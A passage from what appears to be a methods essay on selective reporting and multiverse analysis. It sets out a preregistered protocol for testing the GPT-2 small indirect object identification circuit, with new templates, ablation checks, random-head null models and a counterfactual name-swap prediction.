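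If the human teams had picked their analyses at random from the same collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

That is one explanation, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis may also be the best one, since an expert can know something that most analysts overlook. A low m-value is a reason to ask why the researcher chose the analysis, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

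Interpretability researchers could use the same approach. An agent could try several hundred reasonable ways of finding a circuit, and readers could see whether the published one is typical. This would extend Mahale's work to choices that no single author thought of. However, a researcher who uses agents to search for an attractive result can delete the logs. To get the benefit, journals and conferences would have to ask for the complete record before the agents start.

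### A protocol for the indirect object study

Suppose a researcher has explored GPT-2 small on sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and found the same 26-head circuit they did. She now wants to test the claim that these heads detect the repeated name and copy the other one, and so perform most of the IOI task. The protocol below borrows from the ten steps that Lan and colleagues suggest for auditing patching experiments.

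Before the test, she publishes the list of heads, the word positions where each should act, and the connections between them. She also names the exact model version and commits to one main analysis. In that analysis, she will ablate everything outside the circuit by replacing its activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, then divide the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. She sets a minimum score of, say, 80%, and states how many versions of the circuit she tried on the old templates.

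A colleague then writes 20 new templates without showing them to the researcher, and a script fills each one with 100 sets of names, places and objects. Because sentences from the same template resemble each other, the researcher calculates her uncertainty from the differences between templates. If the circuit's score has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across templates, the average has a standard error of 10 / √20, or about 2.2 points. Adding thousands of sentences from the same 20 templates would hardly reduce the standard error.

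She also checks the ablation itself by ablating all 144 heads, which should reduce the logit difference to about zero. If it doesn't, the replacement values still carry information about the answer, and the circuit's score would be too high.

The multiverse analysis varies four choices. She ablates whole heads or connections, replaces them with averages or with activations from another sentence, and intervenes at only the listed positions or at every position. She measures the outcome as the logit difference, the probability of the right name or the share of sentences that the model gets right. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses. She reports all of them, with separate results for sentences in which the repeated name comes first in the opening clause and sentences in which it comes second.

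For her null model, she draws 1,000 random sets of 26 heads, with the same number from each layer as in her circuit. She doesn't use a network with random weights because any working circuit would beat it. If none of the random sets scores as high as her circuit, the p-value is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.001. The test takes about two million runs on short sentences, which is not much computation for such a small model.

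Random sets are still easy to beat, since most of their heads probably have nothing to do with names. For a harder comparison, she patches heads one at a time on the old templates and takes the 26 with the largest effects. If this set does just as well as hers, tracing the routes between heads did not help her choose her set.

A high score would show that the heads can do the task, but not that they do it the way she describes, so she also registers a prediction about how they do it. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads carry the information about which name occurred twice. She replaces their activations with those from the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". If her explanation is right, the model should now give "John" a higher probability than "Mary", although John is still the repeated name in the model's input. She decides in advance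 that this must happen in at least 80% of sentences.

Finally, she writes down what she will claim in each case:

| Result on the new templates | Claim |
|---|---|
| The circuit reaches 80% and beats both comparisons, and the swap changes the answer | These heads do most of the task on such sentences, largely in the way described |
| The circuit reaches 80% and beats both comparisons, but the swap fails | These heads do most of the task, but the explanation of how is wrong or incomplete |
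| The circuit beats the random sets but not the simple rule | These heads matter, but the detailed search gave no better a set than the simple rule |
| The circuit reaches 80% only when she ablates whole heads | The claim holds for that kind of ablation, and the paper's summary has to say so |
| The circuit reaches 80% on the old templates but not on the new ones | The circuit describes how the model handles the original 15 templates |

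The paper reports the main score with its uncertainty, the spread of the 24 analyses, both comparisons and the templates on which the circuit did worst. It includes the code, the raw outputs and the log of the exploratory runs. If she has to change the plan, for example because a new template is ungrammatical, she reports the result with and without the change. The computing should take a few hours at most, so the longest extra task is probably writing the templates, which takes her colleague an afternoon.
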